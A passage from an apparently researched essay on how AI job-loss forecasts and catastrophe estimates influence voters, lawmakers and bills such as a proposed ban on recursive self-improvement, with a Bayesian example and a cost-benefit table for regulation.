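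If technology causes job losses and workers are responsible for adapting, employers are left out, and nobody has to ask why a company chose to automate or whether it should pay for workers to adapt. Vicsek made a similar complaint about experts who treat technology as the actor. The documents' preference for retraining may have a simpler explanation than anyone's conception of AI, since governments already run training programs and few people object to them.

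A comparison between countries supports the idea that politics influences the remedy. In *The discursive construction of digitalization*, Marenco and Seidl (2021) used interviews and computer analysis of newspaper and policy documents from eight European countries. They found clear differences in how countries described and argued over digital work, including work found through apps. They attribute these differences to national institutions, which strengthen some groups in the argument and weaken others, although those groups can also try to change the institutions.

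The same technologies were available in all eight countries, so the technology alone can't explain the differences. But the study covered digitalization, not AI specifically, and it didn't measure how people conceived of the technology. A German trade unionist and a British minister might both see it as a tool and still want different laws, because unions help to set the rules in Germany but not in Britain.

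### Whether shorter timelines change what voters want

A forecast could also affect regulation through voters, if people who expect to lose their jobs demand protection. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI and robotics to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by a certain year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group. The fourth group read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when machines would take their own job and other people's, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

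The timelines barely changed support for any policy. Their effect on worry is less clear, though the shorter ones didn't raise it much. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release from Menon's university, UC Merced, reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but also that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable.

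This agrees with earlier work. In Zhang's three experiments, reported in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), learning about workplace automation didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers. In European surveys, people who see technology as a threat to their job tend to want more protection from the government, but describing the threat to people in experiments mostly doesn't produce that demand. Describing Corion as autonomous had no detectable effect on support for bans either.

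Menon and Zhang changed the forecast's date but not its picture of AI, so their experiment tests the effect of a timeline, not a conception of AI. Participants also read about the forecast once, from strangers, two and a half years ago. Someone whose employer has since replaced a department with software might react differently to the same text.

Laws can also change without a shift in average opinion. In March, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observed that AI hadn't become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. In May, *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argued that Americans were still far from making concrete demands, because AI wasn't among the 20 issues they cared about most. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill four months later. Politicians may respond to experts or a small number of worried people long before most voters care.

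### Forecasts that change a law and forecasts that defend one

Politicians often quote forecasts, but a quotation is weak evidence that the forecast influenced them. In a Senate speech in the Congressional Record, a senator warned that 100 million American jobs could disappear over the next decade, including 64% of accountants' jobs and 89% of fast food workers' jobs. The figures came from what the senator called "our report". Someone who commissions a forecast and then cites it may have been persuaded by it, or may have wanted numbers for an argument they were already making.

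Suppose a forecast really changes the minds of 20% of the lawmakers who vote for a bill. Of those, 90% cite it in a speech, but so do 80% of the lawmakers who had already made up their minds (all figures are illustrative). The chance that a lawmaker who cites the forecast was persuaded by it is:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

The speech is almost no evidence that the lawmaker was persuaded. Now suppose that 30% of the persuaded lawmakers amend the bill to match the forecast, compared with 3% of the others. There is then a 71% chance that a lawmaker who made such an amendment was persuaded. Researchers should therefore spend less time on speeches and more on comparing successive drafts, looking for changes that make sense only if somebody believed the forecast.

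The order of events can rule out some explanations. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration on November 5, 2026. Reason reports that Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) the next day. In an interview published on November 11, Casar called a narrow bill on the subject a priority for the next Congress. But the bill from September had already listed the automation of AI research as its first precursor, so the estimate can't have inspired that idea. The estimate may have persuaded Casar to put that part of the bill first, or just given him a good moment to talk about it.

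Sanders's position is older still. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes his call for a pause in early September as a renewed demand, while the ban on superintelligence was new. To learn whether a forecast changed his mind, a researcher should therefore look at what happened between his first call for a pause and the decision to add a ban. The best evidence would be notes from meetings with experts and an early draft without the list of precursors.

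A forecast that lawmakers cite only to defend a decision can still affect regulation. It may help persuade their colleagues, or it may stay in the text of the law, where judges can later use it to interpret the law. For example, the naming order's description of AI as something that amplifies human ingenuity changed no legal duty, but the people who write the new definition may start from it.

### Whether to act on forecasts

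*Forecasting AI Progress* argues for using forecasts because they could improve policy and other decisions. The case is stronger because, over the past few years, experts mostly underestimated what AI would soon be able to do. A government that waits for proof may also learn of an ability long after a company has begun using it internally. If the harm is permanent, a rule made after the first clear example comes too late to prevent it.

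One argument against basing regulation on forecasts is that forecasters disagree widely. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics finished at a 0.12% chance of catastrophe and the concerned group at 20%. Lawmakers who choose one of these numbers are largely choosing which experts to trust. A rule based on a mistaken forecast also does harm that is hard to see, such as preventing the discovery of new medicines, and the companies it protects from competition will lobby to keep it. Krafft and colleagues' worry about neglecting present harm also applies to regulation based on forecasts.

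How much this disagreement matters depends on what the rule costs. A rule is worth having if the chance of disaster, multiplied by the share of that chance the rule removes and by the size of the loss, is more than the cost. Suppose a rule would halve the risk:

smallest loss that justifies the rule = cost / (0.5 × chance of disaster)

| Cost of the rule | If the chance is 20% | If the chance is 0.12% |
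|---|---|---|
| **$10 billion, for testing and reporting** | $100 billion | $17 trillion |
| **$1 trillion, for a long pause** | $10 trillion | $1,667 trillion |

Human extinction would be a larger loss than $17 trillion by almost any reckoning, so even a skeptic could support the cheap rule if it halved the risk. To justify the pause on the skeptics' estimate, the loss would have to equal roughly 15 years of world economic output, so their answer depends heavily on how they value future generations. These conclusions also depend heavily on the assumption that a rule would halve the risk. A skeptic who thinks that testing would remove only a thousandth of the risk would need a loss 500 times as large to justify even the cheap rule.

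Expected triggers therefore seem best suited to duties that cost little and are easy to reverse, such as testing models, reporting incidents and protecting a model's files from theft. Criminal bans need stronger evidence, because time served in prison can't be given back if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Reason's complaint about the precursor list is strongest on this point. Lawmakers who believe the danger is close can answer that once AI has shown it can disempower humanity, nobody will be able to enforce the ban. They could partly meet Reason's objection by adding an expiry date to the law, so that Congress would have to review the forecast before renewing the ban.
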